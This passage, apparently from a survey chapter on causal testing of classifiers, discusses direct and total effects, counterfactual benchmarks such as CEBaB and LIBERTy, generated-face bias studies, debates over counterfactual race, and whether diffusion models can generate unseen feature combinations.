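The noise stands for everything else about the patient that affects the headache. If the noise is 0.3, strong light sensitivity gives a sum of 1.6, which rounds to a strong headache. Without light sensitivity, the sum is 1.0, a mild headache.

Now take an invented classifier whose score for migraine is one point per level of light sensitivity and two points per level of headache.

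| Post | Light sensitivity | Headache | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Strong | Strong | 6 |
| Light sensitivity changed alone | Absent | Strong | 4 |
| Light sensitivity changed with its consequences | Absent | Mild | 2 |

Removing the light sensitivity has a direct effect of −2 points and a total effect of −4. The remaining −2 points are the indirect effect, which occurs through the headache. The illness stays the same in both edits, because removing a symptom doesn't change its cause.

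The direct effect measures how the classifier responds to the reported light sensitivity. The total effect measures how the score would differ if the patient had not been sensitive to light. To find out which concept the classifier uses, a tester normally needs the direct effect. If the classifier scored only headaches, the direct effect of light sensitivity would be zero, but the total effect would still be −2. Changing the consequences of light sensitivity as well brings back the confounding that the edit was meant to remove.

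### Edits that produce impossible cases

The direct effect has its own problem, which is that some features can't change alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, met this while studying whether a language model's explanations of its answers help other models predict what it will answer to similar questions. They tried a method by Matton and colleagues (2025), in which a language model lists the concepts in a question and their possible values, then changes one concept at a time. Some of the edited questions made no sense:

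- A cancer patient in her sixties who went through menopause at 40 or later became a patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.
- An entry-level employee earning less than $3,000 a month became an executive on the same pay.
- In a dilemma about a self-driving car, the passengers and pedestrians swapped places but not fates. Crashing into a barrier now killed the people on the crossing, and driving through the crossing killed the people in the car.

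The patient and the car are impossible, but the badly paid executive is only unusual. Mayne and colleagues object that this combination doesn't occur in the data. Their objection seems too strict for separating confounded features, since off-diagonal inputs are useful because the data lacks them. The tester should reject only combinations that can't exist. A tester can still measure the direct effect of the cancer patient's age, for example, by changing it from the sixties to the fifties.

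Mayne and colleagues instead took most of their pairs from existing datasets, choosing records that differ in at most two features and turning them into text with templates. Every combination in these pairs already occurs in the data, so the method can't separate features that always vary together there. For a dataset of questions about social stereotypes, which has no such records, they used Matton and colleagues' method and told a strong language model to make sure each edited question was possible. This excludes cases like the contradictory patient but still allows rare combinations.

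### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what each said about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) while leaving the rest alone. This gave 15,089 texts, including the originals. Other workers labelled the results, and 99% of the edits had the intended effect on the targeted aspect, according to a majority of five labellers.

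Changing the food from bad to good raised people's overall rating by an average of 1.84 stars. It raised the rating from a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, by 1.90 stars. The same change to service raised the ratings by 0.98 and 1.42 stars. The classifier's service effect was therefore nearly 50% larger than the human one, although Abraham and colleagues describe the classifier's effects as well aligned with the human ones.

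The dataset was mainly meant to test methods that explain a classifier by predicting how its output would change if a concept changed. Most of these methods did no better than a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the classifier's output for that review as its prediction.

These edits measure direct effects. If a worker's edit makes the restaurant noisy, the ambiance stays as good as it was, although the noise might have made a real diner enjoy the room less.

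### Texts from a known causal model

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy to test explanation methods too, but they let a changed feature's consequences change with it. They start with a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each feature's value from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from the feature values, a persona (a few invented facts about the text's author) and a template (an outline, such as the structure of a real forum post).

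They make the second text of each pair, which they call a structural counterfactual, in three steps that come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Keep the original noise values, persona and template.
2. Set the chosen feature to its new value.
3. Recompute every feature that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the new text.

GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. Otherwise, random word choices could give the second text a completely different story.

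In one printed example, a male nurse in a psychiatric department becomes a female nurse in intensive care. The department changed because the gender did. Its equation adds 0.5 for men before rounding, and without that 0.5 the same noise value gave a different department. The equations aren't meant to describe real hospitals, and Toker and colleagues argue that they don't need to, because the benchmark measures how a classifier responds to the texts.

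The two interviews also differ in a way that no equation specifies. The man says he trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while the woman says she trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start. This looks like the kind of accidental change that rewriters make. Setting the temperature to zero makes such a change repeatable but doesn't prevent it. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, so by their definition the change is part of the effect of gender, though a tester would probably want to exclude it.

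LIBERTy has three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant, in three grades | 998 |

Human annotators found 94% of the intended feature values in the texts they checked, but only 85% in the personal statements. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the person who wrote one text could have written the other if the feature had been different.

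Toker and colleagues evaluate explanation methods with two measures. Error distance (0 is perfect) is how far the predicted change in the classifier's probabilities is from the actual change. Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) is how often the method correctly ranks the effects of two changes, for instance by predicting that removing a fever lowers the probability of influenza more than removing dizziness does.

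The best method searches existing texts that already have the new feature value for those most similar to the original. It judges similarity with a small model trained on the same prediction task. Averaged over five classifiers and the three datasets, its error distance was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness was 0.74. Asking a language model to rewrite the text did much worse, at 0.55 and 0.49, although earlier researchers had found this the best method on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the earlier result to people and language models both making minimal edits, which lets a language model match CEBaB's human edits without predicting what a change would cause.

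That is probably part of the reason, but the winning method also had an advantage because its similarity model is a version of DeBERTa. When the classifier was another DeBERTa trained for the same task, the method's error distance fell to 0.16. For GPT-4o, the distance was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for rewriting.

The researchers also compared four instructions for the rewriter, using the personal statements. They say the best instruction was to keep the causes of the chosen feature fixed and let its consequences vary, which matches how they made the reference texts. However, in their table, keeping every other concept fixed scored slightly better, with an error distance of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. The rewriter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wasn't given the equations, so it may have got the consequences wrong.

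### Sensitivity to gender in the CV dataset

In the CV dataset, gender has no direct effect on an applicant's quality, but it affects education, which affects quality both directly and through work experience, volunteering and certificates. The true total effect of gender is 0.37, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three grades. A perfect classifier would therefore appear sensitive to gender even if it never used it.

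GPT-4o scored 0.21 for gender. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the two classifiers they hadn't trained on the data, were generally less sensitive to demographic features, and they suggest this is because of the companies' efforts to reduce bias. The total effect can't establish this, because GPT-4o could have scored 0.21 by responding only to the applicants' education, or by responding to gender in a way that offset part of the effect of education. To find out, a tester would have to change gender and keep the qualifications the same. GPT-4o also wasn't always less sensitive. Its sensitivity to race in the nurse interviews was 0.72, the highest of the five classifiers and well above the true effect of 0.48.

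### Generated faces and the role of hair length

Image researchers had already tried to separate a person's features from others that tend to occur with them. A well-known 2018 study found that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Skin colour and hair length were confounded in the study's photographs of members of parliament, where almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair.

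Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, therefore generated faces in which these features varied separately. Their generator, StyleGAN2, turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face. People rated 5,000 generated faces, and the researchers used the ratings to find which changes to the numbers alter each attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers reduced this effect by adjusting each direction of change so that it no longer altered the predicted values of the other attributes.

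They then made 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each image on each of eight properties, including age, facial hair, makeup and how fake it looked. The researchers used these ratings rather than the generator's settings as the true values. After removing ambiguous faces, fake-looking faces and children, they were left with 5,335 images.

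They tested two gender classifiers of their own. On photographs of parliamentarians, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup mattered. The results on the photographs suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas those on the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children.

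Balakrishnan and colleagues estimated these effects with a regression that predicts the classifier's errors from all the rated attributes at once. They give three conditions for reading a coefficient as a causal effect. The model must have the right form, include every relevant attribute, and leave out attributes that the one under study influences, because those would absorb part of its effect.

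The last condition is doubtful for gender. Beards and makeup were strongly correlated with gender in the generated faces, and the regression includes both. If the beard changed because the gender did, the coefficient for gender omits the part of gender's effect that runs through the beard. It may still be a fair estimate of the direct effect, but not of the total effect.

Some unwanted changes also remained. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, which may explain why long hair didn't seem to increase errors on men. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. The earrings could have made dark-skinned women easier to classify, hiding an effect of skin colour. The result is therefore good evidence that hair length matters, but weaker evidence that skin colour doesn't. It is also consistent with the observed error rates, because if the dark-skinned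 women in some population usually have short hair, a classifier misled by short hair will still misclassify them more often.

Balakrishnan and colleagues mostly avoided using another classifier to label the faces, because it might have learned the same confounded features. In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues show that evaluating edits with a classifier can be misleading. They simulated brain scans with and without a small deformation, so they knew exactly what each edit should produce. They split each generator's change into a part along the correct change and a part at right angles to it, which counts as unintended. The generator HVAE did better than MACAW on both parts, but 98% of MACAW's images passed a classifier trained to detect the deformation, compared with only 84% of HVAE's.

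### Whether anyone can change race alone

Balakrishnan and colleagues changed skin colour and reported an effect of skin colour. Describing this as the effect of race would invite an objection from Kohler-Hausmann (2019). In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, she argues that the usual way of detecting discrimination, which compares how people treat two candidates who are identical except for race, depends on a mistaken idea of what race is.

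Most scholars say they see race as a social category that slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created. On this view, race affects where people live, what schools they attend and how others interpret what they do. She argues that to imagine changing a person's race and nothing else, we have to reduce race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. This objection would hold even if changing a person's race were practical. She compares the exercise to asking for the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions, culture and language.

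The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin, whose approach Kohler-Hausmann discusses at length, study the decision-maker rather than the candidate and treat the candidate's perceived race as what changes. Everything that happened to the candidate before the decision-maker perceives their race can then stay fixed. This approach seems to suit classifiers well, since a classifier receives only a text or an image, and a tester can give it both versions of that input.

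Kohler-Hausmann replies that the decision-maker would still have to see two candidates who differ in one isolated trait. If race changes what the other details mean, keeping them the same on paper doesn't keep them the same for the reader. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) return to this answer and point out that it matters in court, where studies that equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination could establish or discredit claims.

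Maya Sen and Omar Wasow propose treating race as a "bundle of sticks" whose parts, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, researchers can change one at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes each part has the same effect regardless of the others, when its meaning may depend on the whole.

A tester can check that assumption for a classifier by trying every combination of name, dialect and neighbourhood. If a name's effect differs between neighbourhoods, the tester can report the interaction. So testers can still measure how a classifier responds to a name, but the objection limits what they can conclude from the measurement. A drop in the score when the name changes is a finding about the classifier, but calling it racial discrimination also requires a view of what race is and which differences in treatment are unfair.

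Some methods for making software fair try to deal with this by tracing separate paths through a causal graph. They might let race affect a hiring score through qualifications, for example, but not through another path. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) says that this might in theory meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge, but that such methods still switch race between black and white at the top of the graph. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) rejects the idea that race can be switched without affecting other features, and points out that these methods assume a causal graph. Testing the classifier can't supply that graph or determine which paths are fair, so somebody has to do both.

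### What readers infer from an edit

Even when an edit changes only one word, readers may infer other differences. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe this problem in surveys about imaginary situations. If a survey describes a country as "a democracy", people also change their beliefs about where it is. Their answers may then reflect the assumed location rather than the form of government. The researchers call the missing condition information equivalence, which requires all versions of a question to lead people to the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study.

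Language models may make similar inferences. If a post reports light sensitivity but doesn't mention headaches, a model could still infer that the writer probably has them. The tester would then have controlled whether the text mentions headaches, but not whether the model infers them.

Dafoe and colleagues found that stating the background facts in every version helps with beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not with other beliefs. Describing a natural experiment helped with a wider range of beliefs, though it adds complications. The description says that something close to chance decided whether the country became a democracy, so the reader has less reason to infer anything else about the country from the outcome.

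In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) give some people information about a possible consequence and withhold it from others. When every version states the same value for the consequence, the experiment can measure the direct effect at that value.

This is easy to replicate with a classifier. Suppose that removing light sensitivity lowers the predicted probability of migraine by 30 percentage points when the post doesn't mention headaches, but by 10 points when both versions report a strong headache. The direct effect is 10 points for patients with strong headaches. The other 20 points may come from what the model infers about headaches from light sensitivity, or light sensitivity may affect the prediction less once a strong headache is certain. Repeating the test with mild headaches and with none would help distinguish these explanations.

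## Whether a generator can produce combinations it has never seen

Suppose a tester trains a generator on the labelled HappyFaces images, hoping to get a smiling face with the word "SAD". The labelled images include no such face, so a generator that matches them perfectly will never produce one. Masking the word on a smiling face and having the generator fill the gap doesn't help, because the generator will write "HAPPY" again. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) likewise argues that generators that follow a prompt and generators that fill gaps both repeat the spurious correlations in their training data, because they learn from that data which things go together.

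This makes the plan look circular. The tester needs the generator to produce images that are missing from the data, but the better it fits the data, the less likely it is to produce them. Any missing combination it does produce must come from an imperfect fit, an assumption built into the generator, or knowledge that the confounded data doesn't contain.

The problem is much less serious when features are only partly confounded. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained generators to draw a handwritten digit in a requested colour. When every combination of digit and colour appeared in training, but some were rarer than others, almost 100% of the drawings had the right digit and colour. When some combinations were missing, the figure fell to 33%.

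### New combinations from an imperfect fit

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* describes DiffDiv, which trains a diffusion model on perfectly confounded images and relies on stopping before the model fits them too well.

To train a diffusion model, a program takes an image x and mixes it with random noise:

z = αx + σ × noise

At low noise levels α is near 1 and σ is near 0, and at high noise levels the reverse is true. A neural network learns to estimate x from z. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, has the network estimate the clean image, moves a small step towards that estimate, and repeats, for a total of 250 steps in DiffDiv.

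For a finite set of training images, the estimate with the lowest possible error is an average of those images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced z. A program that followed this estimate to the end would produce one of the training images. The network can therefore produce a new image, including one with a new combination of features, only if its estimates differ from this one.

The researchers trained diffusion models on three sets of images:

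- about 35,000 drawn shapes whose colour, orientation, size and shape always varied together
- 1,634 photographs from the face dataset UTKFace, in which age, ethnicity and gender did
- 2,914 photographs from CelebA, in which pale skin and an oval face did.

Images sampled from each model at various points over 1,200 epochs (passes through the training data) included new combinations, such as green hearts and female children.

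To count the new combinations among the drawn shapes, the researchers used an oracle, a nearly perfect classifier that they had trained on shapes with every combination of features. They describe three phases:

- **Burn-in:** the oracle classifies many of the samples as new combinations, but the samples don't yet look like the training images.
- **Originative:** there are fewer new combinations, but the images are much more realistic.
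- **Exact:** the model reproduces the training data almost perfectly, and the new combinations mostly disappear.

The high count during burn-in probably means little. Four features with three values each give 81 cells, of which only 3 are on the diagonal. If the oracle has to assign every image to a cell, and it assigns meaningless blobs at random, it will count 96% of them as new combinations. Images are both new and recognisable only in the originative phase, which lasted from about epoch 10 to 100 for the drawn shapes, 450 to 800 for UTKFace and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA.

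This oracle was trained on the missing combinations, so a tester whose data is perfectly confounded couldn't train one. The researchers suggest instead training classifiers on samples from different epochs and choosing the epoch that makes the classifiers disagree most for the smallest loss of accuracy. On the drawn shapes, this gave roughly the same result as the oracle.

### Test sets that show which feature a model follows

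DiffDiv's results depend on the grid and scores that Scimeca and colleagues designed to study equally predictive features. They named the test WCST-ML after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure how flexibly people change their rule for sorting cards.

Networks train only on the diagonal cells and are then tested once per feature on the whole grid, labelled by that feature. All the features need the same number of values, so a feature with too many loses some, and a continuous feature such as age is divided into bands of equal size. Features that aren't under study vary at random, so they can't predict the label.

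No network can score 100% on two of these tests at once, because they label an input differently when its features disagree. When Scimeca and colleagues left the dominant feature out of the test, the networks relied on another easy feature, which was size for the drawn shapes and gender for the faces. Removing one shortcut may therefore just lead a network to use another.

In DiffDiv's results, a network counts as following whichever feature it scores highest on. This simplifies the table below but hides how strongly the network follows that feature. A network that scores 40% on shape and 38% on colour counts as following shape, just like one that scores 100% on shape.

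### Training classifiers to disagree

In its second stage, DiffDiv trains 100 classifiers to fit the diagonal images but disagree about others, much as Daniels and colleagues did. Here the others are 3,000 images from the diffusion model:

total loss = classification error on real images + γ × agreement on generated images

The number γ sets how much disagreement matters. The generated images need no labels, and the researchers didn't filter them.

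The researchers measured disagreement in five ways, such as the distance between each classifier's output and the group's average. They compared generated images with real off-diagonal ones. The ranges in the table cover the five measures.

| | Drawn shapes: colour | UTKFace: ethnicity | CelebA: pale skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of classifiers that follow the shortcut** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
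| Disagreement on generated images | 89–96% | 77–98% | 91–100% |
| Disagreement on real images | 84–99% | 62–94% | 86–100% |
| **Average accuracy on diagonal images** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| Disagreement on generated images | 76–92% | 76–84% | 65–86% |
| Disagreement on real images | 73–87% | 80–87% | 65–84% |

This kind of training worked for a few classifiers at most, although the paper's abstract calls it "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". At least 89 of the 100 classifiers trained on drawn shapes still followed colour, so a majority vote among them would too. Average accuracy on the other features rose by about 8 percentage points in the best case and by half a point in the worst.

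Most of the classifiers also became less accurate. With the only measure of disagreement that preserved accuracy on CelebA, all 100 classifiers still followed pale skin. With another measure, 9% switched to face shape, but average accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of those classifiers may not follow either feature well.

Using real off-diagonal images worked only somewhat better and also reduced accuracy, so the weak results seem due more to the disagreement training than to the generator. But the researchers also used real off-diagonal images to choose γ, so they haven't shown that the whole method works without them.

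An earlier version of the work, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), reported a larger shift. Between 75% and 94% of the classifiers still followed colour, but average accuracy was as low as 62%. The earlier version also claimed that diffusion models can separate features even when they are fully correlated in training. The later paper makes the more modest claim that the models can generate new combinations, which fits the evidence better because a model can produce a green heart by mistake without representing colour and shape separately.

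DiffDiv is more promising for finding alternative classifiers than for fixing an ensemble. If even 5 of the 100 classifiers rely on shape, an engineer could identify one using a few labelled off-diagonal images, as Lee and colleagues did with four labels.

### Why the data cannot guarantee separation

Even unconfounded data doesn't determine which features a generator will represent. A representation is disentangled if each of its parts corresponds to one feature of the input. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone.

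The idea is easiest to see with two numbers. Suppose the size s and brightness b of a shape are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. A generator that represents images by u and v can produce the same images, equally often, as one that uses size s and brightness b. But changing u alone changes both size and brightness. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent, continuous features. Unlabelled images can't show which version is right.

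Separation is still possible under the theorem, but it requires assumptions about the model and the data. In practice, the usual assumptions didn't work reliably. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven datasets. Luck and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers only independent features, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Confounded data is presumably even harder, since nothing in the labelled HappyFaces images indicates that the smile and the word are two features rather than one. But the theorem is about how a generator represents features, not which images it can produce. The generator that uses u and v can make a large, dark shape without a separate control for size.

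Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that two generators can match the same photographs exactly and fit the same causal graph, but produce different images of how a person would look if he were older.

In a version of their example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. A tester wants to age a young man whose hair isn't grey. If hair colour in old age is independent of hair colour in youth, his chance of going grey is 40%. But if everyone who is grey when young stays grey, and a quarter of the others turn grey later, his chance is only 25%, even though the share of old people with grey hair is still 20% + (25% × 80%) = 40%. By the same arithmetic, the photographs are compatible with any chance from 25% to 50%.

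A tester who wants the direct effect of age can avoid this problem by keeping the hair unchanged. Unlabelled features are harder to control. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, half of the people smile at every age. One generator keeps the smile unchanged when it ages a face, and another always reverses it. Both match the photographs perfectly, so realistic images are no evidence that an edit changed only the intended feature. The gained and lost smiles might cancel out in an average effect, but they would inflate a count of changed answers.

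Pan and Bareinboim choose the features that matter and accept any edit that changes them by an amount compatible with the data and the causal graph. The method works only for labeled features, and someone has to supply the graph.

### What a generator needs to see before it can combine features

These results rule out a guarantee, but experiments show that diffusion models often learn to combine features. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained one on drawn shapes that were large or small, red or blue, and circles or triangles. They gave the model a code for each image's features so they could later request a combination. The training set had four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one feature.

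The model learned to produce all the others. Shapes that differed in one feature from something in the training set began to appear around the 20th epoch. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared suddenly around the 40th.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple formula. If the model has a probability p of learning each of n features at any step, the chance that it has learned them all after t steps is

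(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For larger n, this stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply. A model that has learned size and shape but not colour still can't generate a small blue triangle.

With further training, new combinations disappeared in DiffDiv but appeared in Okawa and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because their model can learn from its training data what each part of the code means. A large red circle and a large blue circle differ only in colour, so a model that learns to use the colour code correctly fits the data better. DiffDiv's images contain no such comparison, so its generator can stop producing green hearts without fitting its training data any worse.

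Okawa and colleagues also tried a training set in which the only small shape was a blue triangle, and no other shape differed from it in just one feature. When they asked for a small circle, the model drew a small triangle. Training the model further on some of the missing combinations didn't solve the problem, because it overwrote what the model had already learned.

Perfectly confounded data contains no pair of examples in which only one of the confounded features changes. The two kinds of labelled HappyFaces image, for instance, differ in both expression and word. CoInD, the method that Gaudi and colleagues developed for coloured digits, penalises a generator during training for treating digit and colour as dependent. This penalty builds in an assumption of the kind that the circularity argument allows. But CoInD also assumes that every combination in the training data has a neighbour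 that differs in only one feature, and the labelled HappyFaces images don't meet that condition.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested whether it could produce small blue ones. In some runs it learned to do this after about 8,000 training steps, and in others it never did within the experiment. However, the researchers could get small blue circles from every run after about 6,000 steps by adjusting the model's internal activity or exaggerating the colour in the request.

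After two million training steps on CelebA, a model still didn't produce women with hats when asked in the normal way, but it did when researchers adjusted its internal activity. So a generator that ignores a request for a combination missing from its training data may still be able to produce it.

Vague captions made the task harder. In another experiment, Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in some of the captions for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the model had never seen. As they hid the word more often, the generated triangles went from blue to purple to red, because the model had learned that being red was part of being a triangle.

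A tester with three of the four cells already has some real off-diagonal images and could test the classifier on them. These experiments therefore show that a generator can fill a gap in partly confounded data, which is an easier problem than perfect confounding.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how much variety a generator needs in its training data to produce unseen combinations. They trained diffusion models on coloured shapes, varied the number of colours each shape appeared in, and tested whether the models could generate the combinations left out of training.

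| Average number of colours per shape in training | Correct images of missing combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

Perfect confounding would mean one colour per shape, which is below the tested range. The trend suggests the success rate there would be under 40%. Adding more images of the same combinations made no consistent difference. This matches the circularity argument, because extra red circles contain no information about blue ones.

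The results also depended on which features were combined. When the models had seen 75% of the combinations of shape and position, they produced every missing combination correctly. With 75% of the combinations of shape and number, they drew the right shape only 10% of the time, partly because the objects often touched and merged. Both experiments used simple drawings, and Sethi and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to natural images.

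### Editors trained on broader data

Most testers use a generator that somebody else trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. This avoids the circularity because the outside data can supply what the confounded data lacks. A confounded photograph collection may have no cows on beaches, but a commercial image generator's training data probably includes many beaches, many cows, and perhaps some cows on beaches.

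Several projects in 2023 used generators in this way. LANCE, by Prabhu and colleagues, used a language model to change one detail in an image's caption, such as the background, and then an image editor to change the picture to match. Dataset Interfaces, by Vendrow and colleagues, taught a generator a new word for each ImageNet category and used those words in prompts to place the category's objects in settings such as snow.

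RadEdit, a method for editing chest X-rays by Pérez-García and colleagues, shows that an editor can introduce correlations of its own. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so the two tend to appear together in X-rays, and an editor that removes the collapsed lung may remove the drain as well. RadEdit lets the tester mark both the area to change and the area to preserve. This restores some control, but only if the tester knows about the drain and the two areas don't overlap.

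More recent methods also use pretrained generators to break up known correlations. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) cut out the part of an image that should determine its label and use a diffusion model to combine it with elements from other categories. They then use the predictions of the classifier they want to improve to discard unsuitable results. This is risky because that classifier has learned the spurious correlation.

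Pretrained generators have trouble producing the unusual combinations that testers need. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that diffusion models often fail when a prompt combines things that rarely appear together in their training data. Its method uses a language model to identify the contradiction and write substitute prompts for different stages of denoising. In an example from Park and colleagues, a leading generator of the time drew a red strawberry when the prompt specified a yellow one.

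Such failures are easy to spot when the requested change is missing, but harder to spot when the change is applied to the wrong thing. When Okawa and colleagues requested pandas in unusual colours from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an early text-to-image model, it changed the background or the lighting instead of the fur. A program that checks only whether the picture contains a panda and the right colour might accept these images. A tester could then mistake a classifier's response to the lighting for a response to the panda's colour.

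Newer generators can make stranger images, such as five-legged animals, but Vo and colleagues, who generated those, checked the results by hand. Precise control is still a problem. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained text-to-image models on simple shapes. None of them followed instructions about size, and the best drew the right number of objects only 58% of the time.

Outsiders also usually can't tell whether a pretrained generator saw two features together in training or combined them for the first time. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, could check this for a model with a known training set. Two captions in that set mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described a cow jumping over a candlestick. For SDXL, a widely used generator, the paper lists as unknown whether the same prompts were new combinations.

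Whether the generator has seen a combination before hardly matters for testing a classifier, because an image of a missing combination is equally useful either way. It matters more for predicting whether the generator can produce the next combination requested. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes how to assemble unseen combinations from concepts that a pretrained model already represents, without retraining it. The paper notes that, after broad pretraining, many apparently new cases may be new combinations of familiar parts. If a rare disease or an unusual scanner is not among those parts, a tester may need to train the generator on the confounded data.

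Images from any generator need to be checked for the requested combination. As with Balakrishnan and colleagues' generated faces, this check requires people or a classifier trained on data in which the features don't always occur together. Even then, most of the images that pass will be ones that are easy for the generator to produce. If the generator and the classifier under test were both trained on pictures from the web, the combinations that the generator can't produce may also be rare in the classifier's training data, so the test could miss the classifier's worst errors.

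## Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of almost 200,000 numbers. If a program chose these numbers at random, the result would look like static, because natural photographs take up only a tiny part of the space of possible images. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) explains the manifold hypothesis, which is the hypothesis that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, called the data manifold. Turning a head or widening a smile can move an image along this surface, but adding static or other changes that natural images don't have moves it off.

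Many constructed inputs are off-manifold, which leads to an objection to testing classifiers with them:

1. Training constrains a classifier's answers only on inputs near the training data.
2. Constructed inputs are far from the training data.
3. So the answer to a constructed input shows how the classifier happens to extrapolate, and not which concept it uses on natural inputs.

If fully accepted, this objection would rule out every test of confounded features. Inputs that separate the features are new by definition, and without them a tester can't tell an emotion classifier from a text classifier by their outputs. The objection's conclusion also depends on extrapolation being separate from the concept, but the two overlap. If a concept is a disposition, the way a classifier extends its training to new cases is part of its concept.

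The objection is stronger against some inputs than others. A smiling face marked "SAD" is a new combination of familiar parts, because the training data contained many smiles and many copies of the word. A smiling face with a grey rectangle over the word has a part that the classifier has never seen, so training did not shape its response to that part. Many inputs are in between, such as a cat whose repainted skin looks only roughly like an elephant's.

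An off-diagonal input can still be on-manifold. A snapshot of a smiling person holding a card that reads "SAD" is a natural photograph, even though the labelled HappyFaces images include nothing like it.

### Two thermometers

Familiar parts make a test more trustworthy but don't guarantee a correct conclusion. Suppose a greenhouse has two thermometers side by side, and their readings never differ by more than a tenth of a degree. On a graph of one reading against the other, all the data lie along a diagonal line. Three programs use the readings to estimate the temperature:

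| Program | Both read 20° | First reads 30°, second reads 10° |
|---|---|---|
| A: report the first reading | 20° | 30° |
| B: report the second reading | 20° | 10° |
| C: report the first reading, unless the two differ by more than 1°, in which case report the second | 20° | 10° |

On all the data, A and B agree to within a tenth of a degree, and A and C agree exactly. The constructed input in the last column correctly separates A from B, but it also suggests that C uses the second thermometer, although C has reported the first every time so far. The objection therefore holds for C but not for A and B, and the answer of 10° doesn't show whether the program is B or C.

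An engineer is unlikely to write C by accident, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes how to fool explanation methods that rely on altered inputs by building a classifier that behaves differently on those inputs. Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this behaviour.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

Statisticians often measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the examples and leaving everything else unchanged:

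importance = average error after shuffling − average error before

Shuffling one of two correlated features produces many inputs far from the data. Shuffling the first thermometer's readings could pair 30° with 10° from the second. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

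In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so the true importance of each feature was known. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked both above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9.

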